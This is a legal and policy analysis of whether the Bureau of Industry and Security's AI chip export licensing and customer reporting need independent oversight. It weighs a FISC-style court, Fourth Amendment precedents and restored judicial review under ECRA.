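The FISC depends on what the government tells it. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, contained 17 significant errors or omissions, including several that left out facts in Page's favor. FISC judges had approved all four applications. A lawyer for Page would probably have challenged some of the FBI's claims, but no such lawyer took part. The full record came out only after the inspector general, who had access to the FBI's files, reviewed the applications.

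The court has also approved programs that it did not fully understand. It had been approving the Section 702 program since 2008 when the government disclosed, in 2011, that one part of the program had been picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. The court then found that part unlawful, and the National Security Agency changed its practice. An opinion that the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of Section 702 data. In both cases the duty to report breaches worked only after years of breaches.

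Secrecy also let legal errors last. From 2006, the court authorized bulk collection of Americans' phone records under a broad reading of a business records law. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it. In 2015 a federal appeals court heard arguments from both sides and held that the law did not permit the collection. Congress created the panel of outside advisers that year, largely because of this episode.

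A secret court for BIS would need someone to argue the other side and someone else to audit the files. Without them, it would approve too many of BIS's requests. License hearings could be less one-sided than the FISC's because an exporter knows about its own application and can argue for it, but this wouldn't help the exporter's customers.

The surveillance model also lets the FBI obtain the kind of information that BIS collects without a judge's advance approval. The FBI can get basic customer records from phone and internet companies with a "national security letter", which the company can challenge in court. A BIS subpoena is similar. Under the U.S. Code, if a company refuses to comply, a district court can order it to do so after a hearing. BIS can get information more easily through the license process, because an applicant that withholds its customer's name can expect to be denied a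 license.

The FISC would not issue an individual order for the developer in Shenzhen either. The developer is a foreign company abroad, so the government could collect its communications under Section 702 if doing so met the program's rules. If Congress copied that arrangement for BIS, then about once a year a judge would review the rules for collecting, keeping and sharing customer information. The judge would not normally see the developer's name.

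## Do these rules need a surveillance-style check?

BIS could collect or share too much information about companies' customers, decide licenses unlawfully or as a favor, or fail to enforce its own rules. A court like the FISC would mainly help with excessive collection. The best-documented problems so far involve license decisions and enforcement, where a judge who approves requests for customer data would have nothing to review.

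### Collecting or sharing too much

Congress provided the clearest recent example of customer information being disclosed outside BIS. On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published details of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies.

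The public had good reason to want these facts, but the buyers had given their details to a supplier to get chips and had no say in whether those details were published. Mast's announcement relies on the chairman's authority and does not mention the finding by the full committee that ECRA requires before publication, although the committee may have made one. A small Brazilian start-up in the same files might attract more sympathy than Alibaba, but it would have had no more protection, and its competitors would like to know how many chips it uses.

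An overseer concerned with this problem would need to control what BIS keeps and who receives it. The overseer would also need to protect the files it reads, since each new reader adds a risk of leaks.

### Deciding licenses unlawfully or by favor

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China if it gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. Trump told reporters that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked for permission to sell the chip, he replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something." Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

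ECRA forbids any fee in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing in the Biden administration, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority for the deal was "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process". Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, worried that the money would give agencies a reason to approve sales that harm national security.

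The government said little about its legal position. Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it, as Fortune (2025) reported. A BIS official said that the licenses didn't mention the payment either. The government could therefore argue that BIS had charged no fee, since no license depended on one. That argument is hard to reconcile with Trump's account that the payment was the price of permission. The sums were small at first. By early 2026 Nvidia had earned about $60 million from H20 sales under these licenses, 15 percent of which is $9 million.

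For the more powerful H200, the administration set the share at 25 percent and used a more careful legal structure. A presidential proclamation of January 14, 2026 imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security. The tariff and BIS's new licensing rule both took effect on January 15 (Covington, 2026).

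The license rule and the import duty work together. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China get the milder license review only if they ship from the United States. They therefore enter the United States first, and customs officers collect 25 percent of their value. An American data center that imports the same chips for its own use pays no duty.

Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a tariff on chips intended for any customer outside the United States. A Brazilian buyer can avoid the tariff by having the chips shipped directly from Taiwan, but a Chinese buyer that does this loses the milder license review.

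Under the government's theory, Nvidia pays an import tariff to customs, not a license fee to BIS. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the money without breaking the ban on license fees. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, replies that the separation is "formal, not functional", because a company cannot use the license without paying. Dong also argues that Section 232 does not cover a charge on chips that are only passing through, and that the executive cannot raise revenue this way without Congress.

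The government's best argument is probably that the fee ban, as worded, covers charges for handling an application, while the tariff is due only when Nvidia imports the chips. But on that reading, Congress barred BIS from charging $100 to review an application while allowing the President to take a quarter of the proceeds for approving it, which seems unlikely to be what Congress meant. Dong has the better argument on substance, though a court that reads the ban narrowly could still side with the government.

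Routing the chips through the United States also creates a constitutional problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports from the states. Nvidia ships the H20 from Taiwan, so the government can say that the ban on export taxes doesn't apply to that chip. The H200 leaves from American soil, and as Dong points out, that makes the objection stronger.

Huang's sworn testimony to Congress on December 1, 2026 helped the critics, because presidents do not normally negotiate a national security tariff with the importer. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Huang said Trump "started at 50 percent", and Huang suggested 15 percent before Trump decided on 25.

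Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, went further after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026) reports Meeks's claim that Teter objected to the H20 payment and that the president then looked for a way around the Constitution. Meeks is a political opponent describing closed testimony, so his account deserves less weight than Huang's own words.

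Favoritism is another concern. Huang testified that the White House had solicited a donation from Nvidia for the president's new ballroom. Palmer puts the request at $25 million and says that the H200 decision came months later. An independent investigator would want to examine that sequence, though it does not prove that the donation influenced the decision.

The licensing terms raise a similar concern. Early in 2026, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, sent Teter draft terms for H200 sales, which Teter showed to Alibaba and ByteDance. The drafts included national security conditions, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Chinese companies suggested edits, and at Kessler's request Teter presented their position on a call between US departments. The conditions were supposed to restrain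 the same companies that suggested the edits, although agencies often consult the companies they regulate and some of the edits may have been sensible.

An overseer would again need more than BIS's files, since some of the bureau's career lawyers learned of the 15 percent deal from the news.

### Failing to enforce

According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang also conceded under oath that smugglers or middlemen had diverted some Nvidia chips to China, after earlier denying it. Meeks accused the administration of failing to vet H200 applications carefully and failing to adopt new anti-smuggling rules. The second charge is a little unfair, since the November rule had just added license requirements for five countries.

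The stronger evidence concerns Megaspeed, the company at the center of the smuggling controversy. Teter testified that he told Nvidia to stop selling to it in October 2025. But Nvidia may not have passed this on to the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if as many as 50 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips could not be located. BIS relies heavily on sellers to notice suspicious customers, but sellers make money from the sales they don't question.

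In this account, BIS's enforcement staff behaved fairly well. When Teter asked them about the Megaspeed investigation, they said that sharing such information would be "highly unusual".

A court is poorly placed to correct BIS's failure to act, because nobody brings it a case. An auditor could sample suspicious sales and check what BIS did about each one. The auditor might well conclude that BIS should collect more information about customers, while a privacy overseer would press it to collect less. If one body did both jobs, it would have to settle that conflict itself, and a scandal about smuggled chips would push it toward more collection.

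### The case for an independent check

The argument for outside oversight starts with errors that may never be corrected. Suppose a chip supplier wrongly reports that a Chinese company controls the Brazilian start-up's largest shareholder. BIS refuses the supplier's application, and the supplier tells the start-up only that the chips are unavailable. Like the developer in Shenzhen, the start-up will probably never learn that there was a decision to appeal. The supplier could appeal, but it may prefer to sell the chips to someone else.

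BIS's defenders have a good argument against notifying every customer, since smugglers could set up a new shell company as soon as they learned of an investigation. But that argument doesn't rule out having an independent official check a sample of the reports in secret.

The Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, and took public comments until the end of April 2024. Privacy-minded commenters objected that a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking every customer, including Americans. They also warned that the rule would make it harder to rent a server anonymously, as journalists and dissidents sometimes need to do, and would create stores of identity records that hackers could steal.

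Cloud companies and their trade associations argued instead that the definition of a cloud provider was too broad, that compliance would be expensive, and that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. They also worried about conflicts with foreign privacy laws. Criminals could also sign up with stolen identities. An overseer would do little about most of these problems, because the companies objected to the duty itself. It could do more for the privacy commenters, by limiting how long records are kept and who can search them.

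Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have kept the identity records for two years after an account closed. That is better for privacy than one large government database. Congress made a similar choice for phone records in 2015, when it ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. But Congress also required the government to get the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval for its search terms. Commerce proposed no equivalent requirement for cloud customers' records.

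The most serious long-term risk is probably that the government will reuse customer information for other purposes. A company gives BIS its customer's name so that BIS can judge a chip sale, but BIS can share license files with other departments. An FBI agent interested in the customer for another reason could ask BIS instead of the supplier, and the supplier would then have no chance to object. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies share records about individuals, but it protects only citizens and permanent residents, not companies or foreigners abroad.

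However, BIS's records contain much less than intelligence files. Names, ownership charts and chip counts do not reveal private conversations with a doctor or partner. The comparison with surveillance becomes more convincing if BIS starts to collect chип locations, sign-in times or descriptions of what customers run on rented machines.

### The case against

Opponents of a new overseer can point out that the government already collects reports from many businesses without a judge's prior approval. Banks file more than 20 million reports of large cash transactions with the Treasury each year, factories report their pollution, and employers report their workers' wages. Opponents can also argue that it would be strange to give chip sellers more protection than banks, since the government considers the chips dangerous in the wrong hands.

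This seems right about collection, but a business rule can still have a judicial check later, as tax law does. The Internal Revenue Service collects tax returns without a warrant, but prosecutors who want a return for a criminal case unrelated to tax generally need an order from a federal judge. Congress could require a similar order before police can get BIS's customer files, and this would not delay chip licenses.

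Most customers are foreign, which is another reason to doubt the comparison. A developer in Shenzhen can't vote in American elections and probably has no constitutional right to rent American chips. Section 702 targets foreigners too, but Congress gave the FISC a role there largely because the program also picks up Americans' messages. BIS's current rules collect far less information about Americans, so this argument for a court is weaker here. It would be stronger if Commerce revived the 2024 proposal and providers had to check every customer.

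Speed is also a concern, because license review can already take months, and a buyer can resell chips or move them to another country much faster than that. Requiring a judge to review every application would hurt honest exporters most, because smugglers don't apply for licenses. Supporters of judicial review can answer that under the FISC system, the Attorney General can approve surveillance at once in an emergency and must apply to the court within seven days. An audit after the decision would cause even less delay.

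The last objection is about who should make foreign policy. It is hard to know whether selling H200s to Alibaba makes China more dangerous or more dependent on American technology, and judges have no special ability to answer that question. Elected officials should keep deciding whether to allow such sales, because voters can punish a President who gets it wrong. But an overseer doesn't need a view about China to decide the legal question of whether a payment breaks the fee ban, or the factual question of whether a donation influenced a license.

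These objections show that a judge shouldn't have to approve every customer report, but there is still a good case for independent limits on how BIS keeps and shares what it collects. The objections also don't justify letting the executive branch investigate its own deals with chip companies.

### What the Fourth Amendment requires

Congress would have less to decide if the Constitution already required a judge's approval. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to search a home, but courts are much more tolerant when the government asks a business for records about its customers.

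The closest precedent for customer reporting is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report domestic cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Supreme Court held that keeping the records was not a search, because the government had not yet obtained anything. It also rejected the banks' challenge to the reports, because they were limited in scope and related to a proper purpose. It did not decide whether depositors could object to the domestic reports, because those in the case had not shown that the reporting requirement affected them. Two justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty might be unconstitutional.

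Two years later, the Court considered the customer's rights in *United States v. Miller*. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's records from two banks, which did not tell him. The Court held that he could not object under the Fourth Amendment because the records belonged to the banks, and by giving them the information he had taken the risk that they would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

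But a business has rights of its own. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city law that made them show their guest registers to the police on demand or face up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the requirement 5–4 because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before complying. The city could still require hotels to keep registers. It could also use an administrative subpoena, which an official issues without a judge, as long as the hotel could challenge it before facing a penalty.

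"Closely regulated" industries, such as gun dealing and mining, are an exception, and inspectors there can sometimes arrive without that opportunity for review. BIS might argue that advanced chips belong in the same group. That argument has some force for a company that exports controlled chips, but less for an ordinary cloud provider that rents servers to American shops.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from phone companies. The Court held that this was a search and generally required a warrant, because the records revealed so much about the suspect's life and because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. It left *Miller* in place for ordinary bank records and said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security.

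The Supreme Court extended this protection in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a Virginia robbery had used a warrant to get location data from Google about phones near the scene, and eventually obtained two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The government argued that two hours was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share the data with Google. The Court rejected both arguments. As the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, it left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

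In *Chatrie*, the Court likened the location history to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as private even when they are stored on Google's servers. It also repeated *Carpenter*'s distinction between revealing records of this kind and ordinary telephone numbers and bank records. This matters for cloud computing because a customer's files look like the private documents, while their name and payments look like bank records.

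### Applying the cases to a cloud provider's report

Suppose Congress or Commerce required a cloud provider in Virginia to report its customers. The provider and an American customer would have different rights at each stage:

| What the government requires | Provider's position | Customer's position |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps customers' names, owners and payment details | Little basis to object under *California Bankers* | No search yet |
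| The provider reports names and amounts of computing power | It can object if the duty is too broad or unrelated to a proper purpose | Probably no claim under *Miller* |
| The provider opens its other business files | It should get a chance to object first under *Patel*, unless it is closely regulated | Probably no claim, and no constitutional right to notice |
| The provider hands over records of where and when a person signed in | It should get the same chance to object | Uncertain after *Chatrie*, and stronger if the records reveal a person's movements |
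| The provider hands over stored messages, documents or AI models | It can insist on proper legal process | A good argument that the government needs a warrant |

A BIS subpoena probably satisfies *Patel*, because a company that refuses can argue its case in district court before a judge orders it to comply. An inspector's demand for the same files on the spot, under threat of a penalty, would be less likely to satisfy it. *Patel* probably matters less for license applications, because a supplier is free not to apply.

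The table assumes an American customer. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico from a search by American agents, because he had no substantial voluntary connection with the United States. The developer in Shenzhen would therefore have trouble making any Fourth Amendment claim, even about its files, and the Malaysian data center that rents chips to it probably would too.

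Congress can give customers more protection than the Constitution does. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when some providers may give the government their customers' records, and any cloud reporting rule from Commerce would have to comply with it. After *Miller*, Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which often requires federal agencies to notify a bank's customer and give the customer time to object before they get the records. But that act protects only individuals and partnerships of five or fewer people. If Congress copied those terms for cloud computing, an incorporated start-up would not get the notice that a student renting one chip would.

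## Could the courts supply the check?

Federal courts can already overturn a BIS decision that violates the Constitution or an explicit command from Congress, but companies seldom win such cases. Congress could restore ordinary court review with a short amendment. This would help companies that BIS wrongly denies a license or adds to a restricted list. It would do much less about problems with cloud customer reporting, favoritism and weak enforcement, because the people harmed often don't know about the decision or have no right to sue over it.

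### What the exemption removes

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts BIS's work under ECRA from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Section 553 requires agencies to take public comments on proposed rules. The sections after it govern formal hearings and require agencies to give refused applicants at least a brief reason and, generally, to warn license holders before revoking their licenses.

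Sections 701 to 706, which matter most here, let a person sue over a final agency decision that has harmed them. They require the judge to set the decision aside if the agency exceeded its authority or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. On the second ground, the judge asks whether the agency looked at the evidence and gave a reason that follows from it, not whether a different decision would have been better.

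Companies can still get a hearing in a few ways. BIS must hold a formal hearing before it fines a company for breaking the export rules or for joining a forbidden foreign boycott. A company can also argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its statutory power (an ultra vires claim). And because the list of sections does not include 552, the Freedom of Information Act, a company can still sue BIS for records.

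### A temporary exemption that became permanent

Congress first adopted the exemption in 1949, according to *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure. Congress gave two reasons: it regarded export controls as a temporary extension of wartime measures, and it thought they were closely tied to foreign policy and national security. It repeated the exemption in section 13(a) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which lawyers often cite as the source, and again in ECRA. ECRA has no expiry date, so the first reason no longer applies.

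In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed a Commerce decision despite the exemption. Commerce had accused Dart, an exporter, of sending restricted machinery to Czechoslovakia without a license. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside an agency, dismissed the charges. The 1979 act let a senior Commerce official "affirm, modify, or vacate" that ruling, but the official reversed it, fined Dart $150,000 and barred him from exporting for 15 years. According to Cordell's *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, the court held that the official had no power to reverse the ruling, even though the act declared the official's decisions final.

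Congress then let companies facing penalties appeal to the D.C. Circuit. ECRA keeps the hearing, but its wording does not clearly restore the right to appeal. In 1990 Congress passed a bill that would have allowed limited review of licensing decisions, but President George H. W. Bush pocket-vetoed it.

One exporter had already obtained wider review because the 1979 act had lapsed. In 1984 Commerce refused to let Nuclear Pacific sell radiation-shielding windows to power plants in India. The President was then running the controls under an emergency economic powers law, which has no exemption from the APA. A federal district judge let the company's suit go ahead and rejected the argument that export licenses were too close to foreign policy for a court to review. On that reasoning, exporters could have sought ordinary review during much of the long lapse before 2018, when ECRA ended that possibility.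 A single district judge's preliminary order is weak support for that conclusion, but it does make it harder to argue that judges can't handle license refusals at all.

### Changji Esquel and the "Hail Mary pass"

Changji Esquel Textile runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the region of China where the US government says the authorities imprison Uyghurs and force them to work. In July 2020 Commerce added Changji and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List for involvement in human rights abuses, and said Changji used forced labor. Changji denied this, petitioned for removal and, a year later, sued.

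The government nearly settled with Changji. On July 31, 2021, the interagency committee in charge of the list decided to remove the company on certain conditions (Walton, 2021, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. et al v. Raimondo et al*). The two sides postponed the hearing, but the talks stalled and Changji stayed on the list. Judge Reggie Walton then refused to order its removal while the case went on, and Changji appealed.

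Changji's main argument was that the wording of ECRA didn't allow Commerce to list a company for forced labor. The act requires the Secretary of Commerce to list foreign persons under a policy that names five concerns: weapons of mass destruction, destabilizing conventional weapons, terrorism, threatening military programs and disruption of critical infrastructure. Human rights appear elsewhere in the act, as a general aim of export controls.

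In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled against it. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, wrote that a company making an ultra vires claim has to show three things:

1. Congress barred court review only by implication, not expressly.
2. The company has no other way to get its claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

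Katsas went straight to the third requirement without explaining how ECRA, which expressly bars review under the APA, can satisfy the first. The likely explanation is that ECRA does not mention other kinds of suit. Changji's lawyers argued that this omission entitled them to an easier test, but the court rejected that argument too.

Changji failed the third requirement because ECRA also lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, unless some law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the act's aims, and nothing in the act forbids listing a company for that reason. Changji argued that the specific instruction about the list should prevail over the general power, and that Congress would have had little reason to name five concerns if Commerce could add others. Katsas replied that such arguments can settle a close question about what an unclear law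 means, but Changji had to show a clear prohibition. The court also deferred to the executive branch because the case involved foreign affairs.

Changji also claimed that BIS had none of the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires before it lists a company. Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation could ever count as ultra vires, and added that the court would not examine the facts in any case. The court found only that Changji was unlikely to win, which was enough to deny the injunction. It never considered whether the mill used forced labor, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

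Quoting an earlier case, Katsas called the lawsuit a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last attempt. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) and said that this kind of review is strictly limited. So the Brazilian start-up that loses its chips because a supplier misreported its largest shareholder would almost certainly lose in court as well, since ECRA does not require BIS to get an ownership chart right.

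A claim has a better chance if Congress has written a flat prohibition. Dong argues that ECRA's ban on license fees is such a prohibition, and that companies could therefore challenge the government's share of Nvidia's China sales. The ban is clearer than anything Changji could cite. But if it is a close question whether the H200 tariff counts as a fee, *Changji* suggests that the government would win.

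### What ordinary review can change

In January 2021, six months after Commerce listed Changji, the Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". The listing would have forced Americans to sell their Xiaomi shares. That list was not exempt from the APA, so Xiaomi could challenge its listing under the ordinary test.

The department gave no explanation until Xiaomi sued, and then produced a two-page memo. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the memo relied on two facts. A Chinese ministry had honored Xiaomi's chief executive as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G networks and artificial intelligence. The memo also misquoted the statute, making the definition of a military company look broader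 than it was.

The judge accepted that courts owe the government extra deference on national security, but found that the memo never connected the facts to the conclusion. On March 12, 2021, he blocked the restrictions. Two months later the department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, as JD Supra reported. No judge ever examined the basis for Changji's listing, though the same court heard both cases in the same year.

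| What a company might ask a judge | Ultra vires claim against BIS | Ordinary APA review |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency break an explicit command in a statute? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it misread an unclear statute? | Only if the error is extreme | Yes |
| Did it follow its own regulations? | Probably not | Yes |
| Did the evidence support its findings? | No | Yes, with deference |
| Did it explain its decision? | No | Yes |
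| Was the decision wise? | No | No |

The gap between the two columns has widened since *Changji*. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges hearing ordinary APA cases now interpret such laws for themselves. BIS would still have an advantage. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects courts to keep upholding broad uses of the Entity List, and recommends that BIS protect itself by giving listed companies factual reasons and citing the part of ECRA it relies on, which is roughly what the Xiaomi memo lacked.

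The government often wins under ordinary review too. In 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two disagreed about military uses of its models. The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one, in another opinion by Katsas. He wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Both courts examined the government's reasons.

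*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) shows that a company can bring a constitutional claim even when Congress has barred other review. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments that screens foreign purchases, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The law bars courts from reviewing such an order, but Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains that the D.C. Circuit allowed Ralls to challenge the procedure behind it.

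The court held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, though the President could then make the same decision. The case later settled.

Few of BIS's targets could make the argument Ralls made. Cordell notes that nobody has a general constitutional right to trade with foreign countries, and a company that has never held a license would struggle to claim one as its property. An American exporter whose existing license BIS revokes would have a better argument. The developer in Shenzhen has almost no argument, since the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

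### Evidence that the other side never sees

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might refuse a license because of classified evidence, such as an intercepted message or a foreign informant's report. Section 756.3 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 756*, lets the government give such evidence to the judge *ex parte* (without the other side) and *in camera* (in private). The company argues about the unclassified part of the record, and the judge reads both parts before deciding. By its terms, the section creates no right to review, so it helps the government only in a case brought on other grounds.

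This arrangement protects secrets, but the judge hears only one side on what may be the most important evidence. If BIS relied on the supplier's unclassified report about the Brazilian start-up, the start-up could produce its share register and show the mistake. If the same mistake came from a classified source, nobody in the courtroom would know to correct it. Section 756.3 requires neither an unclassified summary nor a security-cleared lawyer for the company.

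In 1991, ACUS proposed that BIS disclose as much as it safely could, if necessary only to the company's lawyer under a court-style order not to pass it on. Under the proposal, if an internal appeal depended on evidence that the company couldn't see, the Secretary of Commerce or a delegate would have to read it and certify that it was properly classified and supported the decision. Congress could also provide for cleared advisers like those who appear before the FISC. An adviser couldn't discuss the evidence with the start-up, but might still notice that the shareholder's name belongs to two different people.

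Some companies use the Freedom of Information Act to find out why BIS acted. The Chinese memory chip maker YMTC asked BIS for records about its place on the Entity List and sued when it didn't get them. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), it filed a second suit in September 2025 after coming to suspect that its listing was an error. In October a judge rejected BIS's attempt to end the earlier case because BIS had not adequately justified withholding the documents, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). Even if YMTC gets the records and finds a mistake in them, *Changji* suggests that no court will correct it.

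### Restoring ordinary review

ACUS recommended in 1991 that Congress repeal the exemption. It thought much of Commerce's licensing work resembled other regulation, and that the APA already made enough allowance for foreign policy. Its comment requirement has an exception for military and foreign affairs, and courts can't review matters that a law leaves entirely to an agency's discretion. After repeal, BIS would still handle license applications informally, but would have to explain refusals well enough for a company to understand and appeal them.

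This reform would allow lawsuits by suppliers that BIS refuses, companies on the Entity List, and data centers that BIS says have crossed the computing threshold. A judge could competently decide whether a Singapore buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, or whether the November 2026 rule adds together the chips that two unrelated Chinese customers rent, since that depends on the rule's wording. Whether H200s should go to China at all would remain a political question, and Cordell suggests using the courts' existing political question doctrine to separate such questions from those judges can decide.

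The Constitution poses few obstacles to judicial review, because Congress created the exemption and can repeal it. But a court can hear only a real dispute in which someone has suffered an injury, and it normally can't issue the license itself. It sends the case back to BIS, which may refuse the license again with a better explanation. By then the buyer may have bought other chips.

If companies could challenge license refusals in court, their reluctance to sue would probably be a bigger problem than the flood of lawsuits that opponents fear. In *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations*, Pinkert and Blanford (2001) counted only a handful of penalty appeals to the D.C. Circuit after Congress allowed them. License refusals are more common than penalties, so there would be more cases, but lawsuits are expensive, and a company that needs BIS's approval every month may prefer not to sue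 it.

Congress could also restore judicial review in part. The House version of the 1990 bill would have exempted only the discretionary choice of which goods to control. A similar bill today could allow suits over license refusals, Entity List decisions and letters to individual companies, while leaving BIS free to choose which chips and countries to control. Such a bill would cover most of the decisions in which BIS makes findings about a particular company, and the case for it seems strong.

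### One court for export cases

Congress would also have to decide which court hears the cases. ACUS preferred the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which already dealt with trade and technology. A single court would interpret the rules consistently and build expertise. In 1994 a group of trade lawyers proposed the Court of International Trade in New York instead. Pinkert and Blanford thought exporters might be more willing to appeal to a specialized trade court, and pointed out that it already protected sensitive information in cases involving foreign policy.

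The trade court looks like a better choice now than it did then. In May 2025 it ruled that President Trump's emergency tariffs were unlawful, and the Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 that the emergency law did not authorize them. The trade court would also normally hear a challenge to the tariff on H200s bound for China, but a challenge to the matching license rule would go to a different court. A single court with power over both could review the whole arrangement.

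Congress has already tried a faster version of this idea in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets a company that the government excludes from contracts go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) describes Anthropic's use of this route. A short deadline suits a chip supplier that knows BIS has refused it. For customers, Congress would have to make the deadline run from when they learn of the decision, because otherwise most would lose their right to sue before they knew they had it.

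Moving cases to another court changes which judges decide them but doesn't change who can sue. It raises no new constitutional problem if those judges have life tenure, as judges on the trade court and the Federal Circuit do.

Pinkert and Blanford also suggest a cheaper alternative for disputes about how BIS classifies a product. An administrative law judge would decide whether the classification was arbitrary, and nobody could appeal. In a case from the 1990s, an administrative law judge ruled three times that Commerce could not punish the airline Iran Air without proving that it knew it was breaking the rules, and the Under Secretary overruled the judge each time. The D.C. Circuit upheld her power to do so on questions of law, partly to keep the department's policy uniform. Under the proposal, the Under Secretary could no longer overrule the judge, but the Secretary of Commerce may appoint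 these judges, so the department's choice of judge would matter even more.

### A judge for the reporting rules

Neither of these reforms does much to protect customers whose details BIS collects. Congress could instead require the FISC, or a similar panel of judges, to approve BIS's reporting rules each year, on the model of Section 702. The judges would reject any rule on collecting, keeping or sharing customer information that failed to meet standards set by Congress.

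The main advantage is that no customer would need to sue. The judge would review the rules for the start-up and the Shenzhen developer even if neither knew that BIS had a file on it. Companies could still challenge individual demands for records, as they already can with a BIS subpoena. FISC judges have spent years examining limits on keeping and sharing data, so they could review these rules competently, but Congress should not ask them to decide how much computing power is dangerous.

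The Constitution is a more serious obstacle to court review than to the other reforms. Federal judges may decide only cases and controversies, so they may not advise the government on whether its plans are lawful. Courts have accepted the FISC largely because its work resembles issuing search warrants, which judges have always done after hearing only from the government. In *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021), a federal appeals court also accepted the FISC's yearly approval of Section 702's rules, over a dissent. Court review of BIS's program would be harder to defend, because under current doctrine most customer reports aren't searches and need no warrant.

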